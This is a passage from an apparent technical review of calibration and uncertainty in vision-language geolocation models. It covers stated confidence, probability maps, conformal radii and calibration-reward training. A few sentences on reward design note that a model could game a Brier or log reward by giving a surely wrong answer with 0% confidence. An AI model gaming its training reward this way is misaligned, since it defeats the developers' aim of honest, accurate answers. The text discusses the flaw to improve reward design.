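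Stated confidence did so badly mainly because it hardly varied. The models gave the maximum score in 80.7% of usable replies, and another 9.6% of replies contained no readable score. Stated confidence was no better in larger models, whereas the self-check improved from 66% for the smallest models to 75% for the largest. Stated confidence did better on Kim and Kang's text questions, with an average AUROC of 70%, and Qwen3-8B's confidence in the year of a photo was about as informative.

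Even the best signals leave many errors undetected. Suppose a system can decline to answer, but no more than 20% of the answers it gives may be wrong. The models average 62% accuracy on short answers, so with a perfect signal the system could answer about 78 of every 100 questions, 62 of them correctly and 15 or 16 wrongly. With the best version of agreement, it could answer 51.

Ordinary chatbot users can't use most of these signals because they can't see token probabilities. They can ask for a confidence, allow the model to say that it doesn't know, or ask the same question repeatedly. Repetition is simpler for geolocation than it was in the benchmarks, because answers can be compared by calculating the distance between them instead of using a second model to compare their meanings. Open-ended questions also produce more varied answers. Ten answers to an open-ended question had more than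 five distinct meanings on average, compared with about two for a multiple-choice question. Slightly altering the image and the wording between attempts did no better than plain repetition.

### Different confidence in the same answer

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that an answer such as "Porto" does not have its own level of confidence. They made small, deliberate changes to the image while keeping each model's answer identical, word for word. Before the changes, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a median AUROC of 72–83%. Afterwards, the AUROC was 9% or lower for every combination of model and benchmark, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

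These figures are for confidence that researchers compute from inside a model, not for percentages that it writes. The images were also altered on purpose to produce this result, so an ordinary photo shouldn't have the same effect. Some change in confidence would be appropriate even when the answer stays the same, since a blurred photo of Porto deserves less confidence than a sharp one, but the reversal can't be justified.

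Kim and Kang kept the questions, the answers and their correctness fixed, and changed only the text before each answer when they computed the probability of its tokens. That probability averaged 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The same answers looked underconfident in most of the tests with the bare question, but overconfident in all of them with the original prompt.

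Stated confidence was steadier when a model was asked to repeat it. Kim and Kang gave a model its own answer back and had it state the probability again, and the average changed by no more than about two points in any test. But the stated probability did depend on which of several correct names they used for the same answer. This could also happen with place names, since Porto and Oporto are the same city.

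## Giving a region instead of a point

Asking a model the same question 20 times shows which places it might name, but the share of answers near one city, such as Porto, measures only how much the answers agree. An investigator would learn more from an area on a map, drawn by a method that has been tested and found to include the true location, say, 90% of the time. To produce such an area, developers can build a model that outputs a map of probabilities, or someone using an ordinary chatbot can draw a circle around its guess and base the circle's size on the chatbot's past errors.

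### Probabilities on a grid

The older kind of probability map divides the Earth's surface into thousands of cells and treats geolocation as a choice among them. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues made their grid from 4.7 million geotagged Flickr photos. They split cells with more than 1,000 photos and discarded any with fewer than 50, which left 13,662 cells. The cells are therefore small in much-photographed cities and large elsewhere. Some parts of the world have no cell, so the model can't give them any probability, however clear the evidence in the photo.

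Most grid systems report only the most probable cell. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues used the probabilities of all the cells to decide when the system should decline to answer, an approach called selective prediction. Their model put high probability on various cells near the sea when given a photo of a sunset in Hawaii, but concentrated the probability around Egypt when given one of an Egyptian monument. The exact spot is hard to name in both cases, but the guess for the monument is much safer.

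One of their two measures of spread, described earlier, adds up the probability within a chosen distance of the top cell. The other, spatial entropy, takes three steps:

1. Merge the most probable cell with all cells within the chosen distance.
2. Repeat with the most probable cell that remains, until the merged groups hold 90% of the probability.
3. Calculate −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each group.

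If a single group around Porto holds 90%, the entropy is 0.14. If Porto has 50%, Vigo 25% and Florianópolis 15%, it is 1.41. Raising the grouping distance from 25 km to 200 km merges Porto with Vigo and lowers the entropy to 0.72, because the model is more confident about the region than about the city.

The table compares these measures with two that ignore geography, on 3,000 photos and at a distance of 25 km. Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the top probability changes when random parts of the network are switched off.

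| Measure used to decide | Photos answered | Answers more than 25 km off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability near the top cell | 31% | 29% |
| Spatial entropy | 34% | 35% |
| Probability of the top cell alone | 29% | 39% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11% | 58% |

The top cell's probability alone can understate the model's confidence in a city, because two neighbouring cells in the same city can split the probability between them.

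Declining to answer also discards some correct estimates. Of the photos that the best measure rejected, the system would have placed 8.2% within 25 km of their true location. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues treat this as a tiny loss, but the measure rejected more than twice as many photos as it accepted, so the system withheld about a fifth of its correct answers. Their test only ranked the photos, so it doesn't show how often the cells that hold 90% of the probability contain the true location.

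### A probability for every point on Earth

Dufour and colleagues used no grid. They trained a network to move points across the globe, using a technique called flow matching. For each training photo, the software picks a random point on Earth and places a marker somewhere on the shortest path between that point and the photo's known location. The network is given the photo and the marker's position, and learns to predict which way and how fast the marker should move to reach the true location.

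To locate a new photo, the system places a marker at a random point and the network moves it in small steps. The average GeoGuessr score on street-level photos is 591 with one step and 3,744 with 16, and further steps add almost nothing. Markers that start in different places can also end in different places, so if a scene fits both Ireland and New Zealand, some markers can end up in each.

The starting points cover the Earth evenly, which makes it possible to calculate probabilities. If all the markers from a tenth of the Earth's surface end up around Porto, the model gives the Porto area a probability of 10%. For a single location, the system traces the movement back to its starting point and adds up how much the flow squeezed the map along the way:

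log density at the location = log density at the starting point + total squeezing along the path

Dufour and colleagues scored the resulting maps with the log score. These scores are hard to interpret, but each can be converted into an area. A map would score s if it spread its probability evenly over an area of 2³ˢ × 40.6 million km² that always included the true location. Smaller areas are better. Each table cell shows the published score, then the area.

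| Model | Street-level photos | Flickr photos | Animal photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the Earth | 1.22 / 510 million km² | 1.22 / 510 million km² | 1.22 / 510 million km² |
| One peak | 10.13 / larger than the Earth | 0.01 / 41 million km² | 1.99 / larger than the Earth |
| Several peaks | 0.06 / 46 million km² | −0.04 / 37 million km² | −0.23 / 25 million km² |
| Flow matching on the sphere | −1.51 / 1.8 million km² | −3.71 / 18,000 km² | −1.94 / 0.7 million km² |

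On street-level photos, the flow-matching map is on average about as informative as correctly saying the photo was taken somewhere in an area the size of Libya. An area "larger than the Earth" means the map was worse than knowing nothing. The Flickr result is far better than the others, possibly because photographers return to the same spots. *X Marks the Spot* points to geographic overlap between a Flickr training collection and the Flickr tests.

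These scores combine accuracy with calibration, so they leave open whether a region holding 90% of the probability contains the true location 90% of the time. (Dufour and colleagues also report a measure called "coverage", but it compares sampled locations with true ones across a whole collection.)

### Photos that fit many places

A probability map can also show how much a photo reveals about its location. Dufour and colleagues call this localizability and define it as the negative entropy of the map:

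localizability = ∫ p log₂ p

The integral is taken over the Earth's surface and estimated from 10,000 samples. Halving the area over which the probability is spread adds 1 to the score. An even spread scores −3.7 over the whole Earth, 3.6 over India, and 14.3 over a circle with a radius of 25 km.

Their examples mostly match common sense. The model locates a photo of the Eiffel Tower almost to the metre, while a photo of a rural road in India gets a low score because it could be almost anywhere in the country. For a featureless beach, the probability is spread along most of the world's coastlines. A single pin or circle could not represent that answer, which excludes nearly all land without favouring any one coast.

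As a measure of confidence, localizability ignores the distance between possible locations. Two 25 km circles with equal probability score 13.3 whether they are in neighbouring provinces or on different continents. Localizability also depends only on the model's predicted probabilities, so if a model wrongly put nearly all the probability for the Noordwijk photo on Scheveningen, the photo would still score high.

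The spread of the probability also depends on guidance, the setting mentioned earlier that concentrates a map around its most likely places. Dufour and colleagues hid the photo in about 10% of training examples, so the network also learned to predict how markers move without the photo. Guidance subtracts this movement from the movement predicted with the photo, multiplies the difference by a chosen number and adds the result to the movement predicted with the photo. They set this number to 2 for single guesses and 0 for maps, so a map made with the single-guess setting will show too little uncertainty.

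### Newer probability maps

*X Marks the Spot* describes a successor called DIG, published in November 2026. DIG generates a list of numbers that represents a place, instead of moving coordinates, and a second network turns this list into a latitude and longitude. Places that look alike, such as pine forests in Canada and Siberia, can be close together in this representation even if they are far apart on the globe.

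DIG is much more accurate than Dufour and colleagues' model. After training on the same street-level photos, its versions identified the right city for 18% to 25% of test photos, compared with 5.4%. For a forest track in Québec, its possible locations included both Québec and southern Scandinavia, and one of three sampled answers was on the wrong continent. The main comparisons cover accuracy and error distance but don't show whether DIG's spread of answers is any better calibrated. Its samples may well be too concentrated, because it always uses guidance at a strength equivalent to the 2 that Dufour and colleagues used only for single guesses.

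Other recent systems express uncertainty in narrower tasks. *KappaPlace* (2026) recognises which of a set of known places a photo shows and learns how noisy each photo's description is, but it doesn't measure this noise in kilometres. *GeoFlow* (2026) matches street photos to satellite images and predicts a distribution over the distance and direction from a starting guess to the true location.

*Towards Generative Location Awareness for Disaster Response* (Li, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dufour and colleagues' method to photos that people post during hurricanes, fires and floods. Its system, ProbGLC, first produces a probability map, then compares the photo with satellite images and combines the two results using a 50 km limit. The table shows results for one of the paper's two collections, which has 2,080 pairs of ground photos and satellite images from disasters in the United States.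 The researchers held back 20% of the pairs for testing.

| Method | Within 1 km | Within 50 km | Within 200 km | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability map alone | 0% | 68.0% | 84.4% | 165 km |
| Satellite matching alone | 46.9% | 70.7% | 76.2% | 71 km |
| ProbGLC | 46.9% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 156 km |

Adding the map improved accuracy only at 200 km and more than doubled the mean error of satellite matching. Li, Deuser and colleagues say the main benefit is explainability. They suggest that responders put photos with high localizability straight onto a crisis map and send the rest to human analysts. They also suggest that rescue teams use the probability map to set their search area.

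A rescue team would need to know how often the search area contains the missing person, but the published tests measure only how far the final pin is from the true location. Training on disaster photos made the maps more concentrated and raised localizability, which Li, Deuser and colleagues count as an improvement. A more concentrated map is better only if the smaller search area still contains the true location often enough.

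### Turning past errors into a radius

Conformal prediction can put a region around the pin of any model, because it uses only the model's answers and the true locations. A newsroom could apply it to a chatbot as follows:

1. Collect 99 photos with known locations. They should be typical of the photos the newsroom wants to check, and the model shouldn't have seen them in training.
2. Have the model locate each photo, always with the same prompt.
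3. Measure the error distances and sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of photos, α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage this is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
5. Use the 90th smallest error as the radius of a circle around every new pin.

If the 90th smallest error is 420 km, the newsroom can report each new location as "within 420 km of this point" and expect to be right 90% of the time.

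If the new photo is the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99 errors. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025), which uses the method to keep robots clear of pedestrians, gives the general rule that, if there are no ties, a new value is no larger than the k-th smallest of n old ones with probability k/(n + 1). The rule does not depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the model is.

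A worse model gets a larger circle, and so does a tester with too few photos. With eight photos, 90% coverage requires the ninth error in the list (9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up), but there are only eight. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), a robotics paper, handles this case by adding an infinite error to the end of the list. On a globe, the circle would then cover the whole Earth. The smallest usable sample is nine photos for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

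The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 photos that the newsroom might have collected. The true coverage of the circle from any one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, or by about 1 point if the set has 999 photos.

A fixed radius has to be large enough for the difficult photos, which makes it far too large for the easy ones. *X Marks the Spot* reports that DIG, combined with a system that searches a database of photos, placed 64.1% of 3,000 varied Flickr photos within 200 km, 78.1% within 750 km and 89.6% within 2,500 km. For photos like these, a circle meant to contain the true location 90% of the time would need a radius of slightly more than 2,500 km. It would cover an area larger than Russia, even for a photo of the Eiffel Tower.

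### Scaling the model's own radius

The circles can vary in size if the model states a radius with each pin. The stated radius doesn't have to be accurate, but it should be larger for harder photos. Instead of sorting the errors, the tester sorts the ratios:

ratio = error distance / stated radius

If a model gives a radius of 50 km and its estimate is 100 km off, the ratio of error to radius is 2. If the 90th smallest of 99 such ratios is 3.2, every new radius has to be multiplied by 3.2 to reach 90% coverage.

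| Radius stated by the model | Radius for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 16 km |
| 50 km | 160 km |
| 400 km | 1,280 km |

The factor of 3.2 corrects the model's overconfidence, and the model's own radius separates easy photos from hard ones. Epstein and colleagues also used a conformal method when they added a fixed amount to numerical ranges. A radius of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the tester should set a minimum radius, such as 1 km.

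In *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds*, Amiri Shahbazi and Baheri (2026) tested this kind of scaling on a sphere, though not with photos. Their model predicted the direction of the Earth's magnetic field a year ahead. Each direction is a point on a sphere, so the regions are circles, as on a globe. A separate program estimated how hard each case was, and they divided the errors by that estimate. They sorted the test cases by estimated difficulty into six equal groups.

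| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 90.2% | 68.9% |
| Scaled radius | 90.2% | 85.5% |

The average area was almost the same for both methods, so scaling mainly made the regions smaller for easy cases and larger for hard ones. The correlation between estimated difficulty and actual error was 0.52. Amiri Shahbazi and Baheri suggest that a fixed radius may be better if this correlation is below about 0.15. A newsroom can calculate the correlation between the stated radii and the errors for its 99 photos. If the chatbot gives a radius of 50 km for nearly every photo, scaling won't help.

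They also tried rectangles in the sphere's equivalent of latitude and longitude. On simulated data, these needed about 26% more area than circles for the same coverage, because a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles. For the same reason, errors in a photo's location should be measured in kilometres, not degrees.

### Regions that are not circles

If the clues fit Porto and Florianópolis equally well, a circle that includes both cities also includes a large part of the Atlantic. Conformal prediction can produce a region in two pieces if the model gives a probability for each cell on a map. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) uses a suitable rule for a simpler task, in which a vision-language model matches images of rooms with descriptions. The same rule would work for map cells. For each of the 99 photos, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the cell containing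 the true location, and uses the tenth lowest of these as a cutoff. For a new photo, the region is every cell with a probability at or above the cutoff.

The region could then be a few cells around Porto and a few around Florianópolis, or a thin line of cells along many coasts. Regions made this way would contain the true location for 90% of photos even if the model's probabilities were badly overconfident, because the cutoff comes from the model's past results.

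In *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction*, Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) did something similar for medical images, where a model has to mark a point on the body. They treated choosing the point as a classification problem, which allows irregularly shaped regions. They report that these regions were better than those of existing conformal methods in both coverage and size.

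A chatbot's short list of candidates is harder to use. If the list omits the true location for more than 10% of the known photos, no cutoff can give the listed places 90% coverage. The tester would have to add "anywhere else on Earth" to the region or accept lower coverage, such as 70%.

### When the new photos are different

The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability. If someone shuffled the 99 known photos together with the new one, nobody should be able to tell which one was new. In practice, the new photos must resemble the old ones in subject, quality and difficulty.

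Ordinary use can easily break this assumption. A radius based on holiday photos is probably too small for footage from a war zone. A newsroom that uses the chatbot only when its own staff are stuck will give it harder photos than the 99 it started with. If the known photos came from public websites, the model may have been trained on them and located them unusually well, which also makes the radius too small. The errors have to be measured again after an update to the chatbot or a change to the prompt.

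Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all photos. Suppose 80 of every 100 photos come from countries with plenty of photos online, and the circles contain the true location for 96% of those 80 but only 66% of the other 20. Overall coverage is still 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%. For someone who works on the less photographed countries, the circles would miss the true location about one time in three, despite the 90% guarantee. Schneider and Bell's date ranges for artworks had the same problem, with coverage far lower for the 15th century than for the 18th.

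No method can remove this problem entirely, because a guarantee that holds for every kind of case separately is known to be unattainable (Fuchs, Bary and Macq, 2026, *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*). Testers can reduce the problem by calculating a separate radius for each country that the model names. With enough photos with known locations for each country, 90% coverage then applies to the photos that the model places in Paraguay, but not to the photos taken there, because the model may have placed many of those in Brazil.

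### Giving nearby errors more weight

Lou, Luo and Meng (2024), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, developed a method for errors that vary from place to place. It gives more weight to past errors from nearby locations, because nearby places tend to be alike. It then adds up the weights, going from the smallest error to the largest, until the total reaches 90%. The error at that point becomes the margin. Suppose a model that predicts house prices has made errors of $10,000, $30,000 and $200,000. If their weights are 50%, 42% and 8%, the margin is $30,000, because the first two weights add up to 92%. With equal weights, the margin would be $200,000.

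One test used house prices in and around Seattle. The 90% ranges contained the true price for 93.67% of homes. Ranges from bootstrapping, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data, contained it for at most 81%. The method's ranges were wider in the north of the area than in the south, so a buyer could see where the predictions were less reliable. In simulations, the method worked less well when the errors had no geographic pattern, although its ranges still contained the true value more than 86% of the time.

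Lou and colleagues built their method for spatial prediction, where the location is known and the model estimates something about it, such as a price. With a photo, the model has to estimate the location itself. A tester could measure distances from the model's guess instead of the true location, but the method would then fail when the guess is far off. If the model places a Paraguayan road in Spain, the method will use the model's past errors around Spain and may draw a small circle there.

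Weighting past photos by how much they look like the new one avoids this problem, because it doesn't require a location. Fuchs and colleagues tested this with vision-language models that sort ordinary images into categories. Weighting by the models' standard measure of image similarity did no better than treating all past images equally. After the researchers transformed that measure so that its values were no longer proportional to similarity, the lists of possible categories became significantly shorter on average and kept their overall coverage guarantee.

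There seems to be no published test of conformal prediction on photo locations estimated by a vision-language model. One of the closest studies is *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025), which covers estimates of a building, a floor or a pair of coordinates. Those errors can be no larger than the site, whereas a chatbot can place a photo on the wrong continent, and a few such errors among 99 photos can determine how large the circle has to be.

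## Training a model to state its confidence

A conformal correction changes only the circle around a model's pin, but developers can also change the model itself. Ellinger and Groh trained models to give less specific answers when unsure. Other researchers have trained models to state their confidence more accurately, mostly through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

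The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Mehul Damani of MIT says this reward "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty" (MIT EECS, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*).

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence with each answer, then subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

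reward = y − (q − y)²

where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it states 80% confidence, it receives 0.96 for each right answer and −0.64 for each wrong one, an average of 0.64. If it states 100%, it receives 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, an average of 0.60. Under the simple reward, it would average 0.80 whatever confidence it stated.

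When a model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This incentive depends on the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible reward by giving an obviously wrong location for every photo with 0% confidence.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score would bring back a version of this problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

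Damani and colleagues trained a small text model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE in points.

| Training | Same kind of question | Six other sets |
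|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 53 | 53.3% / 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 37 | 53.9% / 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 3 | 56.2% / 21 |

In the middle row, the ECE equals the share of wrong answers in both columns, which is what a model gets if it states 100% every time. This result adds to Kalai and colleagues' argument, which explains why models guess but not why they sound sure. Training with a reward that ignored confidence left the model apparently certain of every answer. But the untrained model was already very confident, averaging about 93% if it was overconfident throughout, so this training can account for only a small part of the overconfidence.

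RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was still large, at 21 points. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence in separate attempts at the same question.

### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration*, published in April 2026, adapts this reward to images. A model can answer wrongly because it misperceives something in the image, such as the letters on a sign, or because it describes the scene correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, for example that a Ferris wheel by the Dutch coast must be the one in Scheveningen. A single confidence figure doesn't show whether the model's perception or its reasoning is in doubt. The researchers also argue that expectations a model learned from text can hide its uncertainty about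 the image.

Their models therefore describe the image first, then reason and answer, and finally give two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning. Software converts these to percentages and takes their harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

If visual confidence is 20% and reasoning confidence is 100%, the overall confidence is 33%. An ordinary average would be 60%, which is too high for a sound argument based on a sign the model probably misread.

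The reward compares the overall confidence with whether the answer was right, as in RLCR. Training the visual score is harder because nobody has labelled the model's descriptions as right or wrong. The researchers instead calculate a target from the model's own behaviour:

1. Software hides a random 80% of the image and measures how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. If they hardly change, the description probably didn't come from the image.
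2. It measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens while writing the description. A wide spread suggests that the model was unsure what it saw.
3. It combines the two measurements into a number between 0 and 1, which is high when the description depends on the image and the model was sure of its words.

The reward falls as the squared gap between this number and the stated visual confidence grows. The reasoning score has no target of its own and improves only through its effect on the overall confidence. When an answer is poor, a further adjustment increases the penalty on the most visually uncertain words in the accompanying description.

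This target measures the model's certainty, which is only a rough indicator of whether a description is correct. Gemini 3 Pro labeled 1,500 descriptions as correct or incorrect, and the target separated the two groups with an AUROC of 74.6%. If a model clearly sees a sign but always misreads it the same way, the target will be high, because the misreading depends on the image and the model produces it with high certainty.

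### Results on visual problems

The researchers trained the models on 12,000 visual problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Most of these cover maths, diagrams and school subjects, and none covers location. The table gives average accuracy and then ECE in points. (The InternVL figures are averages over 12 benchmarks.)

| Model | Untrained | RLCR | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 51.6% / 42.1 | 70.4% / 16.7 | 72.7% / 9.8 |
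| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.0% / 40.1 | 73.1% / 17.1 | 76.1% / 7.1 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | – | 65.6% / 20.9 | 68.9% / 10.3 |

VL-Calibration had a lower ECE than RLCR for all three models, and its accuracy was two to three points higher. Asking for two scores without the separate visual target gave the 4B model an ECE of 16.4 points, almost the same as with RLCR. Adding the target reduced it to 12.1, and the extra penalty on uncertain words reduced it further to 9.8.

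In one test, the researchers removed the images from a set of maths problems, which made the problems impossible to solve. This resembles estimating where or when a photo was taken when it contains no clues. The untrained 4B model still gave an average confidence of 69.8%. RLCR reduced this to 53.2% and VL-Calibration to 21.8%. With the images present, VL-Calibration's average confidence was 83.4%.

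The gains were much smaller on ordinary photos. The A-OKVQA benchmark contains questions that need common sense and general knowledge about the scene in an image. The untrained 4B model already had a low ECE there, at 2.2 points, which VL-Calibration reduced to 1.7 and RLCR increased to 11.2. For the 8B model, VL-Calibration left the ECE almost unchanged, at 5.9 points compared with 5.7. The large average improvements come mainly from maths and diagrams, where the untrained models were badly overconfident.

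Some confident errors remained. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, the most common cause was that the model misperceived a detail or described one that wasn't there. Other errors came from faulty reasoning shortcuts or from assumptions that overrode the image. The review counted any wrong answer with confidence above 40% as a confident error. That is a low bar, since a calibrated model should be wrong 55% of the time when it states 45% confidence. Still, the method was designed to catch visual mistakes, so their being the most common cause is a weakness.

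### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026) found that Qwen3-VL 4B's stated confidence often barely changed when researchers replaced its description of an image. They also replaced the reasoning and the final answer, and tested the same model after VL-Calibration training. Another model wrote five alternatives to each description and each chain of reasoning. The researchers then measured how much the tested model's probabilities for all possible confidence scores changed, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They counted values up to 0.1 as almost no change.

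The table shows how often confidence barely changed. The ranges cover four maths benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL 4B | The same model after VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The researchers conclude that calibration training can make confidence depend less on the reasoning. The test is weak evidence of this for the description, because the alternative descriptions had to stay consistent with the image, and two accurate descriptions of the same picture should lead to similar confidence. The figures for the final answer are harder to defend, because two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

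The comparison between the two columns is also uneven because VL-Calibration gives two scores and the researchers averaged the change in both. A new description might reasonably affect only the visual score, in which case averaging halves the change and can bring it below 0.1. The increase was also much smaller for the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79% for descriptions. According to the appendix, calibration training reduced this independence among the other methods tested, including RLCR, so any increase may be specific to VL-Calibration.

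A better test in the same paper introduced real errors. A large model wrote a correct description and reasoning for each problem. A smaller model then changed one detail of the description, such as a colour or a count, in one version and one step of the reasoning in another. In a third version, software changed the answer. A model that checks its work should be less confident in the versions with errors. On average, confidence fell by only 5.9 points for the untrained 4B model and 5.3 after VL-Calibration. For the 8B model, it fell by 8.4 and 6.5 points. Errors in the description had the least effect.

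The effect of training on the 4B model could be due to chance. The more important result is that all four effects were small, although some of the errors were hard to spot. A separate model, asked to pick the version with the error, succeeded in only 72–76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Hiding the written description and reasoning while leaving the answer visible lowered the models' confidence by 4.3 points (4B) and 7.9 points (8B) before VL-Calibration training. After training, hiding the same text raised confidence by 1.2 and 1.8 points, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

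### Accurate without reading its own reasoning

A defender of calibration training can reply that stated confidence doesn't have to come from the written reasoning. The model still has the image and the question, and its internal computations may reflect a difficulty that it leaves out of that reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports this with evidence from a text model, in which calibration training mainly changed how the later layers turned internal signals into a stated confidence and did not lower confidence uniformly.

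Damani and colleagues' results also offer some support. Their models normally wrote an analysis of their own uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers told an RLCR model to skip this analysis, its ECE on familiar questions rose from 3 to 9 points, which was far below the 37 points of the model trained only for right answers. The RLCR model still wrote out its reasoning about the question, so the experiment shows only that it could stay much better calibrated than the other model without the separate analysis.

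VL-Calibration also improved discrimination, raising the 4B model's average AUROC on the 13 benchmarks from 52% to 76%. The model couldn't have achieved this by learning only one typical accuracy for each benchmark. It might still have learned typical accuracies for easy and hard kinds of problem within each benchmark, as *Mirage* suggests.

Confidence based on such averages can be useful. Suppose a model has learned that it places western European street scenes within 25 km of the true location 70% of the time, and forest roads 10% of the time. By stating these figures, it is calibrated on both kinds of photo without checking any clue. It stays calibrated even if it still states 70% when it misreads a street sign, because the 30% error rate already includes errors caused by misread signs. However, a reader who notices the mistake should disregard the 70%.

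The problem is worse with unfamiliar photos, such as drone footage of a flooded town, because the learned averages may no longer apply. A model that based its confidence on the clues might be less confident when it found hardly any. *Mirage* tested VL-Calibration on two broader sets of visual questions and found much less benefit than on the usual benchmarks.

| Model and question set | ECE before training | ECE after VL-Calibration |
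|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, MM-Vet | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, GQA | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, MM-Vet | 40.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, GQA | 33.8 | 24.6 |

Calibration got slightly worse for the smaller model and remained poor for the larger one. A low ECE measured on one kind of image may not hold for another, as with a conformal radius. *SAVOR* (2026) tries to link confidence more closely to the image by also rewarding the model when its confidence in an individual passage matches whether the image supports that passage. In location estimates, such a passage might be the claim that a sign is in Portuguese.

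### A reward for locations

RLCR needs each answer to be either right or wrong, so the easiest way to adapt it to location is to set a maximum distance. For example, an answer could count as right if the pin is within 25 km of where the photo was taken. Training on photos with known coordinates would then allow automatic checking. Zhang and Wang's confirmation task already uses such a limit, set at 150 metres.

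The training photos would have to include some with very little evidence of where or when they were taken. Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs to create doubt. A developer could similarly blur signs or crop a street scene to bare pavement.

A single distance cutoff gives a model little reward for improving on hard photos. With a 25 km cutoff, a pin 26 km off counts as a miss, the same as one 9,000 km off. If a model has a 5% chance of being within 25 km and states that chance, its average reward is only 0.0025. If it instead stated separate confidences for 25, 200 and 750 km and the rewards were added together, it could earn more for naming the right part of the world. With chances of 5%, 30% and 80%, the average total would be 0.0025 + 0.09 + 0.64 ≈ 0.73.

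VL-Calibration weights the calibration penalty twice as heavily as correctness. Leaving aside the visual term, a model that accurately states its chance p of being right then gets an average reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. It could get zero instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The models' accuracy rose in training, so they evidently didn't exploit this on a large scale. But many photos offer less than a 50% chance of a guess within 25 km, so a location reward should give the calibration penalty no more weight than correctness.

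A developer could instead reward regions. The model would give a pin and a radius meant to contain the true location 80% of the time, and training would minimize this penalty:

penalty = radius + 5 × (distance from the edge of the circle to the true location, if it lies outside)

This is a one-sided version of the interval score used for dates. With a radius of 100 km, the penalty is 100 for an error of 60 km and 100 + 5 × 200 = 1,100 for an error of 300 km. The expected penalty is lowest when the error exceeds the radius 20% of the time.

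The two kinds of reward would lead a model to behave differently on ambiguous photos. In the earlier example of two equally likely towns 600 km apart, the 25 km reward favours a pin on one of the towns with 50% confidence. The region penalty favours a pin at the midpoint with a radius of 300 km, because a circle centred on either town would need a radius of 600 km to reach the other. An investigator would probably prefer to have both towns named. Training a model to name both would require a score that evaluates several candidates at once, such as the energy score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to distributions over answers in text models.

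Rare errors of thousands of kilometres would dominate the region penalty. *QuantSightBench* (2026) deals with a similar problem in numerical forecasts by taking logarithms before calculating the interval score, which keeps the score proper. A developer could do the same with the radius and the error distance after setting a minimum of, say, 1 km for both, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

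### What geolocation models learn from now

Nobody seems to have published a geolocation model trained with a calibration reward. Researchers who use reinforcement learning for geolocation reward other things. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the distance between the guess and the true location. *GeoVista* (2025) gives a larger reward for the right city than for only the right state, so "Los Angeles" earns more than "San Francisco" for a photo taken in Los Angeles. *REVERSE* (2026) rewards accurate locations, correctly formatted replies and good use of search tools.

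*Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the problem of overconfidence. Besides rewarding the right country and city, it penalizes descriptions of things that aren't in the photo and uses a separate model to estimate whether the photo can be located. None of its three rewards compares a stated confidence with the outcome.

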